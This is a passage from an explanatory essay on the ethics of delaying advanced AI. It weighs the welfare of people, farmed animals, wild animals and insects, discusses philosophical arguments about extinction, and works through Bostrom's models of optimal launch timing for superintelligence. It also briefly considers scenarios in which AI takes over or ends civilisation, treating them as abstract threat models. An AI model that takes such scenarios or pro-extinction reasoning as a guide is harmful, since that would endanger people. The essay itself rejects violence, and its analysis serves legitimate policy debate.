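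A higher failure rate can improve the balance of enjoyment over suffering. With αM at 1, average enjoyment exceeds average suffering by 0.10 when two in three animals fail, by 0.14 when nine in ten fail, and by 0.04 when ninety-nine in a hundred fail. Groff explains that very painful failures use up more of the budget when failure is more common, so natural selection favours milder suffering. He agrees that the argument is speculative and deserves little weight.

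In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor (2026) argues that this reasoning leaves out much of what animals feel. Hunger has to keep hurting no matter how often an animal is hungry, or the animal will stop looking for food. Prey animals may need to stay anxious even when no predator is near. Pain from internal parasites or arthritis can continue long after it stops being useful, and natural selection does little to remove it if the animal can still reproduce. Permanent bliss, by contrast, would probably make an animal neglect what it needs to do to survive.

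A high death rate among the young doesn't guarantee that their pain is mild, either. Gloor compares mayflies, which live for a day or two as adults, with sea turtles. A mayfly has little use for pain that teaches it to protect an injured leg. Most baby turtles also die early, but the survivors need their limbs for decades, and there is no evolutionary reason for pain to begin only after the dangerous early period. He recommends looking closely at how particular animals live instead of trying to settle the question with a general model.

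There is little direct evidence on this question. Veit (2025), in *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*, says that he and Heather Browning found no empirical support for the common assumption that wild animals lead terrible lives, though they did not claim that those lives are wonderful. He surveys evidence that many species experience fear, frustration, anger and something like grief. These emotions can help an animal survive, but evolution favours animals that reproduce, whether or not their lives are worth living. Veit doubts that the emotions generally lead to enough later happiness to make up for the suffering they involve.

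Data on lifespans are only limited evidence of whether wild animals have good lives. *The expected value of wild animal welfare is framed by age-specific survivorship* reports that the average lifespan across the populations studied was only 16 per cent of the species' maximum. Wild Animal Initiative's *Age-specific survivorship frames the expected value of wild animal welfare* hypothesises that animals fare better at ages when they are more likely to survive, since hunger, disease and predators cause both stress and death. But the group does not know where the line between good and bad lives falls for any species.

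Counting short lives can also be misleading, because the yearly balance adds up time rather than counting lives. Suppose a thousand fish hatch, 998 die after a day, and two live for two years. The two survivors account for 1,460 of the 2,458 days lived. If they do well, they could outweigh the hatchlings, unless dying is intensely painful. Cod hatchlings are much harder to outweigh. If a million live for a day each and one survives for ten years, the survivor accounts for less than half a per cent of the time. The total may then depend on whether cod can already feel pain when they hatch.

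### Fish and insects could outweigh everyone else

Wild fish number in the trillions, and even one trillion would be 125 per person. If wild fish have the welfare range used for farmed fish, 125 of them have seven times a person's capacity for welfare. An average position of −0.09 for these fish would cancel out the person's +0.6, while +0.09 would double the total.

Insects have an even larger effect. Common estimates put about ten quintillion alive, which is more than a billion per person. Rethink Priorities' lowest median estimate of an animal's capacity for welfare is 0.002 of a person's, for silkworms, and it allows for the chance that they feel nothing. At that figure, a billion insects together have two million times a person's capacity for welfare, so an average position of −0.0000003 among them is enough to cancel out the person's welfare.

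Weighting animals by neuron count reduces the effect but does not remove it. A beetle with 50,000 neurons would have less than a millionth of a person's welfare range, but the combined range of a billion such beetles would still be about 600 times that of one person. This method can also raise neuron count to an exponent. People outweigh the ants, termites, springtails, mites and tiny worms in the soil only if that exponent is at least 1.17, which means that the capacity for feeling falls faster than the number of neurons.

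Anyone who gives insects even a small chance of feeling should therefore expect them to determine whether the world is good on balance, and nobody knows whether their lives are good or bad. The total would be hugely positive if insects enjoy their lives, as Jayterwahl suspects, and hugely negative if their lives are bad. One could avoid the problem by ignoring very small chances of sentience or very faint feelings, but more data on insects wouldn't settle whether to do so, because that is a decision about ethics or how to handle risk.

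As with the island's wild birds, however, if insects would live on without people, the effect of a delay on them depends on how people change their numbers and the quality of their lives. Some studies report that insect populations have fallen by more than three quarters, though a fall measured in some places may not apply worldwide, and losing species is different from losing individuals. Such a decline could be the largest improvement in the world's recent history if insects have bad lives, or the largest loss if they have good ones.

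### When pleasure and pain do not simply add up

In the calculation so far, one unit of suffering cancels out one unit of happiness. Applying a suffering-focused view requires knowing how much of each there is, which a single satisfaction score doesn't show. A person at +0.6 might have 0.8 units of happiness and 0.2 of suffering, in which case suffering would have to count four times as much as happiness to bring the score down to zero. If the person instead has 1.2 units of happiness and 0.6 of suffering, counting suffering twice as much is enough.

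Some people hold that no amount of pleasure can make up for extreme suffering. In a reply to Groff, one reader says it will always be obvious to him that suffering dominates in nature, because other animals' pleasure cannot outweigh unbearable suffering. He thinks most disagreement about nature is about values rather than facts. On his view, the present balance is negative however well most people and animals live, since some are always in extreme pain.

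Other views also value knowledge, friendship and achievement, even when these do not make anyone feel better, which usually gives more weight to people relative to animals. Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting the idea that only feelings matter might reduce its animal estimates by about two thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain matter a lot on most other views too. In the table above, a two-thirds reduction would shrink the farmed animals' contribution from about −1.1 to −0.4 and make the total about +0.2.

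A critic of the 2023 estimate thinks two thirds is too small a reduction, because the estimate relies on examples of fairly minor achievements and relationships. Farms can also look worse on these views. A caged hen cannot build a nest or bathe in dust, and someone who values the use of natural abilities may count that as a loss in addition to her frustration.

Cutting the insects' total by two thirds would hardly matter because there are a billion insects per person. To outweigh that total, human knowledge and relationships would have to be worth vastly more than the feelings that come with them. Someone could hold that no number of insect pains outweighs a friendship or a great discovery, but that would exclude insects from the comparison in much the same way as the strictest suffering-focused view excludes happiness.

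| Assumptions | Present balance |
|---|---|
| People only, neutral point at about 2 | Positive |
| People only, neutral point at 6 | Negative |
| People and farmed animals, median welfare ranges | Negative |
| The same, with animal figures cut by two thirds | Positive |
| People and farmed animals, weighted by neuron count | Positive |
| Insects included, with lives slightly bad on average | Negative by a very large amount |
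| Insects included, with lives slightly good on average | Positive by a very large amount |
| Nothing can outweigh extreme suffering | Negative |

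## Extra years before an unavoidable catastrophe

Whether the present is good or bad matters most if advanced AI will end civilisation whenever it arrives. A delay then cannot improve the odds of a good transition, and there is no good future for it to hold up. Only the value of the added years, v0 × T, is left in the calculation. This is the situation jayterwahl had in mind on LessWrong, and the argument against buying more time goes like this:

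1. Advanced AI will end civilisation, and a delay only makes this happen later.
2. The added years will be much like the present.
3. Years like the present contain more bad than good.
4. So adding those years makes things worse.

The conclusion follows if nothing good or bad happens after the catastrophe.

### A small chance of escape

Few people who expect a catastrophe think it is certain. Even the essay that started the LessWrong discussion included advice to be ready for unexpected good luck. One participant wanted to slow AI down to give alignment researchers more time to get lucky, but admitted that the odds were low.

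Delay can be worthwhile even if it only slightly raises the chance of averting the catastrophe. Suppose three extra years are worth −1 each and averting the catastrophe would be worth 1,000 units. Delay is then worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the future is worth a million units, an increase of just over three in a million is enough. The argument against delay therefore works only if the chance of escape is almost exactly zero, or if the future after an escape would be worth little or be bad.

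Postponing a catastrophe is also easy to confuse with preventing it. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers the claim that extinction can never be a great loss, because whatever caused it would otherwise have caused it slightly later. He compares this to the death of a young woman hit by a bus. If the bus had hit her a little less hard, she might have lived a few more weeks with terrible injuries, so she would seem to lose very little by dying that day. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, he thinks we should instead judge her loss by imagining that the accident never happened.

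A delay that leaves the danger in place is like those few extra weeks. Someone can think the added years aren't worth having and still think extinction would be a terrible loss, because in calling it a loss they are comparing extinction with a future in which the danger has gone.

### How the delay affects the added years

The added years may not resemble the present if the delay requires drastic measures. Suggestions on LessWrong included stopping the supply of computer chips indefinitely and undoing several years of chip improvements. One commenter replied that many ways of slowing technology would make people's lives much worse, or mean that fewer people lived at all. The commenter thought this might be worth considering to save the whole future, but was much harder to justify for three more years.

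This objection applies even if the present is good. Suppose civilisation has ten years left, each worth +1. A measure that adds three years but lowers the value of every year to +0.7 reduces the total from 10 to 9.1.

A longer delay can justify a larger sacrifice. The same commenter wondered about smashing all computers, or keeping them at their 1999 level. Someone who hopes for a vast future would see that as a clear loss, but someone who expects only ten more years might not. A century at +0.5 a year is worth 50 units, five times as much as ten years at +1. The commenter anticipated the objection that people able to agree on smashing every computer could probably just agree not to build advanced AI.

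Drastic measures could also make a bad world less bad. If they made people poorer, and so people bought less meat, the gain for farmed animals might exceed the loss for people. The proposals made in 2026 are much milder. Audits and limits on training new models would barely affect most people's daily lives or the number of animals on farms, so it is reasonable to assume that the years they add would resemble the present.

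### What the will to live shows

One commenter replied to jayterwahl that people cling to life and work hard to keep others alive, and that this everyday fact counts for more than any philosophical argument that life is bad.

Another commenter was not convinced, because someone can stay alive without enjoying life. An extreme example is a victim whose torturer keeps them alive. The will to live is good evidence only if bad experiences reliably make people stop trying to survive. The commenter thought this was probably, but not clearly, true of humans.

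There are reasons to doubt that people's will to live shows that a few extra years before a catastrophe would be good for them. Natural selection would favour a fear of death even in animals with bad lives. People also put up with bad years because they hope for better ones. A student may endure three miserable years of training for a career she expects to love, but this doesn't show that those years are good in themselves. If the world ends before she qualifies, she will have had only the miserable part. The will to live is therefore better evidence about the whole life someone expects than about the next few years.

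Another reply was that experience is not all that matters. On this view, like a test score, pleasure and pain show how well someone is doing at life but are not the point of it. Keeping promises matters too. Gulf News' *Would human extinction be a tragedy?* similarly argues that people take part in worthwhile human practices because they find them good, so the world would lose something if they stopped. To the objection that this is a loss only from a human point of view, the article replies that philosophy is also a human practice, so people cannot ask the question from any other point of view.

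If that is right, three more years of such activities have some value even if they bring more pain than pleasure. But some things people care about take longer than three years. A son could keep a promise to look after his dying mother in that time, but a scientist might never finish her life's work.

None of these replies applies well to animals. A hen has no promises to keep, and her struggle to escape a fox isn't enough to show that her life is good. Almost any animal that can struggle to survive will do so, however bad its life is, including animals on the worst factory farms.

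Leaving animals out could change the answer. On the middle estimates for farmed animals given earlier, the combined balance for people and farmed animals would be slightly negative even if every person had the best life possible. It would be positive only if human life had value beyond how it feels, or if the estimates for animals were too high.

### Does the argument favour extinction now?

If three extra years would be bad because they resemble the present, the next three years are probably bad too. Suppose the catastrophe is ten years away and each year is worth −1. Ending the world today would then avoid 10 units of harm. Many people would take this as proof that the argument contains a mistake, but they would still have to find it.

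One answer is that killing everyone today would also destroy any remaining chance of escape. The case for immediate extinction therefore depends on the catastrophe being nearly certain, as does the case against delay. But this answer doesn't settle whether extinction would be good if the catastrophe were certain.

Mogensen has examined several arguments that human extinction could be desirable. He told the career advice charity 80,000 Hours that people who doubt the value of human survival are mostly concerned about animals. Their argument assumes that current trends will continue, which he does not find obvious. Near-universal acceptance that slavery is wrong came fairly suddenly, and attitudes toward animals could change in a similar way. This possibility is a good reason to want humanity to survive in general, but a much weaker one if everyone will die in three years, because the change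 would probably come too late.

Mogensen also questions whether enough bad lives can always outweigh good ones. Many philosophers think a hundred wonderful lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living, in which people feel almost nothing apart from hearing a slightly pleasant jingle now and then. It also seems plausible that enough of these barely good lives could make up for a million lives that are only just bad. If both claims are true, the hundred wonderful lives should be able to make up for the million bad lives too, or for a billion. Mogensen says the full proof needs some more technical assumptions.

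One version of this idea gives each life two scores. The first measures higher goods, such as knowledge and autonomy, and the second measures ordinary pleasures and pains. The second score only breaks ties in the first. If one person scores (1, 0) and a million hens score (0, −1) each, together they score (1, −1,000,000), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0). Three extra years would then be good if they added anything to humanity's first score, no matter how many hens suffered mildly during them.

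The hens' suffering may not be mild. Mogensen cites one author who describes chickens raised for meat lying in dirty litter for most of the day and developing blisters and sores. Two others conclude that these farms do not cause suffering on a large scale, noting that the birds have plenty of food and water and that only about 5 per cent die before slaughter. Mogensen thinks it is reasonable to hold that such lives, if bad, are only just bad. But he warns in the interview that people should be suspicious of this reasoning because it is so convenient for them.

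The choice of unit also matters. A child born at the start of a three-year delay would die at three, so the delay would create no new wonderful lives and could only extend lives already under way.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

A stronger argument for extinction is that nothing can make up for the worst suffering. 80,000 Hours and Mogensen discuss Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a beautiful city whose happiness depends on the constant suffering of one child. Most citizens accept this, but a few leave for good. People who sympathise with those who leave may think no amount of happiness for others could justify the child's suffering.

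The New Statesman (2021) asks readers to choose for themselves between immediate extinction and an hour of electric-shock torture followed by a period of pleasure and other good things. People who have never been tortured are ill-equipped to answer. Survivors often say they cannot convey how bad it was, and agony seems hard to remember accurately. The usual judgement that a good life makes up for brief agony may therefore come from people who don't know how bad the agony would be.

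In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that the idea also follows from principles many people accept. One is that enough bad lives can always outweigh any group of good lives. Another is that a group of people in constant agony is worse than any number of people whose only trouble is an occasional annoying buzz. Together with some structural assumptions, these principles imply that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can outweigh it.

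Someone can avoid the conclusion that three extra years are bad by rejecting either principle. They can also set the threshold at suffering so extreme that nobody will ever experience it, though that looks rather arbitrary. Denying that enough bad lives always outweigh good ones also weakens the argument from farmed animals.

Some people have also argued for extinction on the grounds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, adding a happy one makes no difference, and any future generation will include some miserable people. Mogensen shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose Afryea exists with a welfare of 5. Adding two people at +1 each doesn't make the world worse, because adding happy lives makes no difference. It seems better if the two newcomers are instead at −1 and +5, since one loses 2 and the other gains 4. So a world with Afryea alone is not better than one that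 also contains a miserable person and a happy one.

The same reasoning makes it hard to show that extra people improve the world. If happy lives can cancel out a bad effect without being good themselves, they may cancel out a good effect too.

Mogensen still suspects that extinction would be very bad, though he thinks these arguments should make people somewhat less sure of it.

### Why a bad year isn't a reason to kill

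Even if the next ten years would be bad on balance, that alone wouldn't give anyone the right to end the world. In the earlier island example, the hens make the balance negative, but someone who poisoned the well would still be a murderer.

In his report, Mogensen considers which outcomes are better, without assuming that people must always bring about the best one. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes the same distinction in a reply to his work on suffering. The view that nothing outweighs extreme suffering does not by itself imply that extinction is desirable all things considered, and it matters how extinction happens.

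In another essay, the Center for Reducing Suffering imagines a world where everyone strongly prefers not to have children and nobody is worse off for it. Humanity dies out without violence and without anything being done against anyone's will or wishes. If this seems much less terrible than a massacre, then part of the horror of extinction comes from the killing. Simon Knutsson, who writes about whether an empty world would be better, rejects violence but thinks it is fine to argue that people should stop having children, or that humanity should not spend resources on its own survival.

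These distinctions matter for a delay because an AI catastrophe would kill billions of people who want to live. A company that expects its next system to cause one has a duty not to build it, even if its staff think the present world is bad on balance, and by waiting three years it avoids killing anyone during that time.

A government deciding whether to force a company to wait is in a different position, because it is protecting people from somebody else. A duty not to kill may not settle what the government should do, but there are also duties to rescue people. A lifeguard should rescue a drowning man without first weighing the harm to the chickens he will eat. If duties like this apply to whole populations, a government could have good reason to delay the catastrophe by three years even if those years make the world worse.

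### What the catastrophe would leave behind

An AI catastrophe might not end the suffering that makes the present bad. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that anyone who cares only about reducing suffering should welcome a weapon that kills every human instantly and painlessly. Mogensen points out that this overlooks animals. They could still suffer after every human had died, so total suffering might not be as low as possible.

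The effect on animals depends on what the AI does. It might convert the whole planet into factories and kill everything, or it might kill people and leave nature alone. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that AI systems would not need to eat, so intensive farming would disappear, but that systems with values very different from ours would probably be indifferent to wild animals.

If wild animals survived the catastrophe, they might spread into the space people left. Mogensen cites estimates that land vertebrates have declined by 28 per cent on average over forty years and marine vertebrates by 22 per cent, so there may be a lot of room for recovery. If the additional animals had bad enough lives, each extra year with people would be better than the year without them that it replaced, even counting the animals on farms.

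AI systems might also have good or bad experiences. Mogensen notes that their capacity for both could be much greater than that of humans. If they suffered after taking over, a delay could replace some years of their suffering with years like the present.

Finally, an AI might take control without killing anyone, and people might go on eating meat from factory farms. The farms would then exist with or without a delay, so the animals' suffering would be no reason to want the takeover sooner.

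## What delay means for people alive today

If advanced AI might go well, delaying it can take years of life from people alive now, because some of them will die before it arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (working paper, version 1.0), Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the danger of human extinction from AI, calculates how long people alive today should want to wait. He takes a person-affecting view that considers only their interests and sets future generations aside.

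About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them at once. Without it, the disease will eventually kill them.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the calculation is a choice between launching advanced AI today and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

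(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The threshold is high mainly because 1,400 years is so long. If advanced AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

The general version also allows for how good life is. Launching is better than never launching if:

**x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)**

In the example, a person's yearly chance of dying is m0 = 1/40 before advanced AI and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. A year of life is worth q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If later years are twice as good as present ones, the threshold rises from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent.

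### If present life is bad

Bostrom assumes that q0 and q1 are both positive. He doesn't consider what happens if present life has no value or is worse than nothing, but the formula is easy to extend to those cases.

If q0 is zero and q1 is positive, the threshold is 100 per cent, so any risk short of certain death is worth taking. If q0 is −1 and q1 is +1, the threshold is about 103 per cent, so even certain death counts as acceptable, because dying today has a value of 0 and living another 40 years at −1 has a value of −40.

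The result changes again if life after the launch is also bad. With q0 and q1 both at −1, a successful launch would replace 40 bad years with 1,400 bad years. Launching would then be better than never launching only if the risk of death were *above* 97 per cent.

However, q0 measures how good people's own lives are. Someone who thinks the world is bad on balance because of factory farming therefore has no reason to make q0 negative, and the evidence on people suggests that it is positive on average. Adding the animals alive today would change little. Chickens raised for meat usually live for only a few weeks, so nearly all those alive today would die before a one-year delay ended. Most of the animals that would suffer during a delay don't exist yet, so a view that counts only those alive now leaves them out.

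### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never. In the next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and Bostrom looks for the launch date with the highest expected value. If the launch is T years away and the risk by then is P(T), the expected value for someone alive today is:

E(T) = (q0 ÷ m0) × (1 − e^(−m0 × T)) + (q1 ÷ m1) × e^(−m0 × T) × (1 − P(T))

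The first part is the value of the years people live while they wait. The second is the value of life after a successful launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait and by the chance that the launch goes well.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover seven levels of initial risk and seven speeds of safety progress. These are the best waits when the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year:

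| Model | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% yearly discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and later life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns to longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Faster progress can shorten the best wait, but so can very slow progress. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years. If it instead falls by only 1 per cent of its level each year, it is best to launch at once, because too many people would die before the risk fell much. The longest waits occur when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. One entry in Bostrom's table seems to be a mistake. For a 95 per cent risk falling by 1 per cent a year, the table gives 14.3 years,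 but his formula gives 31.4.

Discounting future years at 3 per cent reduces 1,400 years of expected life to the equivalent of about 33 present years. This makes the gamble of launching less attractive and the best delay longer. But if life after the launch is much better than life now, an impatient person may want it to begin sooner, so discounting can also favour an earlier launch.

Diminishing returns mean that an extra ten years matter less to someone who will live for centuries than to someone who will die young. Bostrom's main version raises the discounted value of a life to the power of 0.74, so doubling that value makes the life worth only about 1.67 times as much. A person with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling that value and dying now. This formula doesn't work for negative numbers, so it can't represent a life worse than nothing, but an alternative formula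 that Bostrom uses as a check can.

Even in the cautious versions of Bostrom's calculation, the best launch date carries a large risk that everyone dies. With discounting, better later lives and diminishing returns all included, a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year is still 20.6 per cent on that date.

In the basic model, the best launch date doesn't keep moving back as time passes. The best time to launch is when the risk falls below a fixed level, so after one year of a three-year wait there are two years left. One LessWrong reader had worried that people following the model would never launch, because the best wait might be three years today, three more next year, and so on.

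### How much the sign changes the date

Whether present life is good or bad makes little difference to the timing in the basic model. Take a current risk of 20 per cent, with q1 at +1 and no discounting. Another year of waiting has three effects:

- People live through one more year of present life, worth q0.
- About 2.5 per cent of them die. Each loses an 80 per cent chance of 1,400 years, so the average loss is 0.025 × 0.8 × 1,400 = 28 years.
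- If the risk falls by s, the average gain is 1,400 × s years.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile if:

q0 + 1,400 × s > 28

s > (28 − q0) ÷ 1,400

For a very short wait, if q0 is +1, the risk has to fall at a yearly rate of 27 ÷ 1,400, or 1.93 percentage points. If q0 is −1, the rate is 29 ÷ 1,400, or 2.07 points. Differentiating E(T) at T = 0 gives the same condition. For a full year's wait, the required falls are 1.95 and 2.10 points.

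The best launch date hardly changes either. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, changing q0 from +1 to −1 shortens the best wait from 9.4 to 8.8 years. Someone with a bad life would prefer certain death to never launching, but they could still do better by waiting for a safer launch, because one more bad year matters little compared with a better chance of 1,400 good ones.

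The sign of q0 matters much more when people have less to gain from a successful launch. If a launch would give them only 60 more years, the risk would have to fall by 0.33 percentage points a year for delay to benefit them when q0 is +1, but by 3.67 points a year when q0 is −1.

Discounting has a similar effect because it makes distant years count for little. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the required falls are 1.3 points and 7.5 points. For the 50 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 11.3 years if q0 is +1, but launching immediately is best if q0 is −1. The sign of q0 therefore matters unless someone expects an enormous gain and cares almost as much about the distant future as about next year.

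The basic model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its yearly death rate of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, more than three times the actual 62 million. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young enough to survive the next few years. With the actual death rate, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut a 20 per cent risk by about 0.55 percentage points when q0 is +1, or 0.69 when it is −1. The case for a delay of a year or two is therefore stronger than the tables suggest. The gap between the model's death rate and the actual one would shrink over several decades as the people alive today grew old.

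### Growth against risk

Economists have studied a similar trade-off using income instead of lifespan. Bostrom describes a model from Charles Jones's 2024 article *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. Jones's utility function, which converts consumption into welfare, contains a constant that sets how much better life is than no life.

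A simplified example with a single risk shows the effect of such a constant. Death is worth 0, a year at today's income is worth b, and AI would make everyone ten times richer. If welfare rises with the natural logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the gain is 2.3. The highest tolerable risk of death is then 2.3 ÷ (b + 2.3), which is 32 per cent if b is 5 and 70 per cent if b is 1. If b is zero, any risk short of certain death is worth taking, as in Bostrom's model when q0 is zero.

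The better life already is, the less sense it makes to risk it for more money. This matters more here than in Bostrom's timing model, because people gain much less from being richer than from living 1,400 more years.

The tolerable risk also depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If becoming ten times richer adds only 0.9 to a year worth 5, the tolerable risk falls from 32 to 15 per cent. If people would also live twice as long, it rises to 58 per cent. Bostrom reports the same two patterns in Jones's results. How long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value, and the planner can accept far more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

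### The old, the sick and the poor

Whether someone alive today should want delay depends partly on how long they have left to live. Under the formula above, with a current risk of 20 per cent and q0 at +1, someone with 60 years left should want to wait another year if it would cut the risk by at least 1.3 percentage points. Someone with ten years left should want to wait only if it would cut the risk by at least 7.9 points, because they are much more likely to die during that year.

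Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because sick and old people can't wait as long, and people with poor lives have less to lose and more to gain. He thinks people in poorer countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower.

Giving priority to the worst off can also change whether present life counts as good or bad on balance. If nine people are at +1 and one is at −1, the average is positive, but if the person at −1 counts ten times as much as each of the others, the weighted total is −1. However, a failed AI launch would also kill the nine people with good lives, and they may not want to take that risk for the tenth person's sake.

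One reason to favour a longer wait is the idea that a life is complete at about 70. On this view, old people have little to lose or gain, while an early launch might kill children who would otherwise have had a full life. Bostrom thinks this idea appeals to people mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which advanced AI might remove. He also cites a study in which most hospital patients aged 80 and over valued extra time highly, even in poor health. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

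### When to pause

A pause may be more useful after developers have built a powerful system than before, because researchers can then test the system itself. Bostrom therefore distinguishes the time before advanced AI exists from a pause between building it and using it widely.

In one of his scenarios, advanced AI is five years away, and research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is 0.3 years if the risk today is 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent.

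If people could also speed up the first stage, the best launch date would be 3.7 years earlier than expected if the risk were 20 per cent, and 3 years later than expected if it were 80 per cent. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Lifland proposes almost the opposite, which is to pause research as soon as possible.

The lengths of these pauses depend heavily on the assumption that the fastest progress ends after exactly 3.6 months and the next stage after 1.3 years, so the best pause in both cases lasts until progress slows down. Nobody knows how long such stages would last, or whether they would happen at all.

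Developers also don't know how dangerous a system is when they finish it. In another version of the model, they run tests and launch sooner if the results are good. Testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years in one scenario and lengthens it from 3.9 to 5.1 years in another. This supports deciding in advance which test results would justify a launch, instead of fixing a date.

Bostrom doesn't think these calculations settle what governments should do. A pause might come too early, move research to military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. He is more favourable to a leading company using some of its lead to pause, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up.

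### Leaving out future people

The most controversial assumption in Bostrom's paper is that only people alive today count. The mathematician Olle Häggström notes in *Full speed ahead!* that this is unusual for Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. Häggström worries that policymakers will act on the results, while Bostrom can say he was only working out what one ethical view implies.

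Some LessWrong readers went further and called the assumption sociopathic. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend it as the right view overall, but he thinks it could be part of a more complicated view and that it is worth finding out what each part implies. He also said that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

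Even a modest concern for future people can change the best launch date a lot. One reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the basic model, if the risk that AI causes human extinction starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch for people alive today is in about 9 years, with a risk of 32 per cent and a life expectancy of 774 years. Giving up a tenth of that life expectancy would let them wait about 22 years, and the extra 13 years would halve the risk to 16 per cent.

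### What people want besides longer lives

People alive today also want things that a count of life-years leaves out. They may want their children to be happy, the world to continue, or life to stay recognisable. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He says a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

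Bostrom considers people's concern for their families but thinks it roughly cancels out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. In his replies on LessWrong, he agreed that people also want the world not to end, but said this needed a separate analysis. This is a large omission, because someone can want humanity to continue without having any particular future person in mind. If most people alive today feel that way, a calculation of what is good for them should include that wish.

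Some people might also prefer an earlier launch, for example because they badly want to see a cure for a disease. But a high average life expectancy doesn't show that people would agree to the gamble, and Häggström would require their consent even if the gamble would be good for them.

### Who gets the extra years

In the models, everyone shares the benefits. If only one person in a hundred got 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average would be 53.6 years. The tolerable risk in the launch-or-never model would fall from 97 to 25 per cent, and 99 people in a hundred would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Poor people, whose interests seem to favour an early launch, might be among the last to get the new treatments.

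Another objection starts from a note in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The launch-or-never model therefore gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, provided the survivors get 1,400 years of life. The critic considers the second plainly monstrous. But the second leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is worse.

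Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These replies explain why somemight reject the second deal, but they don't make the first more attractive, and risks of about 20 per cent are still acceptable in the later models.

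In the models, death is also the worst possible result. Some critics fear that powerful people could use advanced AI to keep others in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years at −1 instead of death, the tolerable risk in the launch-or-never model would be about 49 per cent.

### Other ways to live longer

Advanced AI may not be the only hope of a much longer life. One critic complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough without advanced AI. Bostrom does consider a case in which death rates fall to 1/1,400 as soon as a powerful system exists, even before its launch. If that system is available now and carries a 95 per cent risk, the lower death rates lengthen the best pause from 6.3 to 24.7 years.

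Bostrom agreed in his replies that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer waits, but said that progress had been slow so far. Less powerful AI might speed it up. If so, a delay that held back only the most advanced systems would lead to fewer deaths than one that held back all medical uses of AI.

### Whether a delay kills people

Even if a delay leads to more deaths, those who impose it have not necessarily killed anyone. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure has not harmed the patients who would have received it, whereas a factory that gave them cancer has. Another replied that a forced pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop a life-saving operation.

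A government-imposed pause uses force, as in the surgeon's case, but the launch it prevents would also endanger people who haven't agreed to the risk. If a launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, preventing it avoids 1.6 billion expected deaths. But if the risk will be the same next year, a one-year pause only postpones those expected deaths, and up to 62 million people who might have been saved die in the meantime.

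## What delay means for the long-term future

The calculations for people alive today leave out everyone who might live after them. Bostrom had planned a second analysis for the same paper, of the timing that would minimise the risk to humanity's whole future, but he set it aside because the text was already long. He had made the main argument about that future in 2003. That argument assumes, as we will for now, that a good transition leads to a valuable future.

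### What a second of delay costs

Stars give off energy that nobody uses. A civilisation that had spread through space could use it to support people with good lives, so the later it starts, the fewer of those lives there will be. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and a century of delay would mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion for every second.

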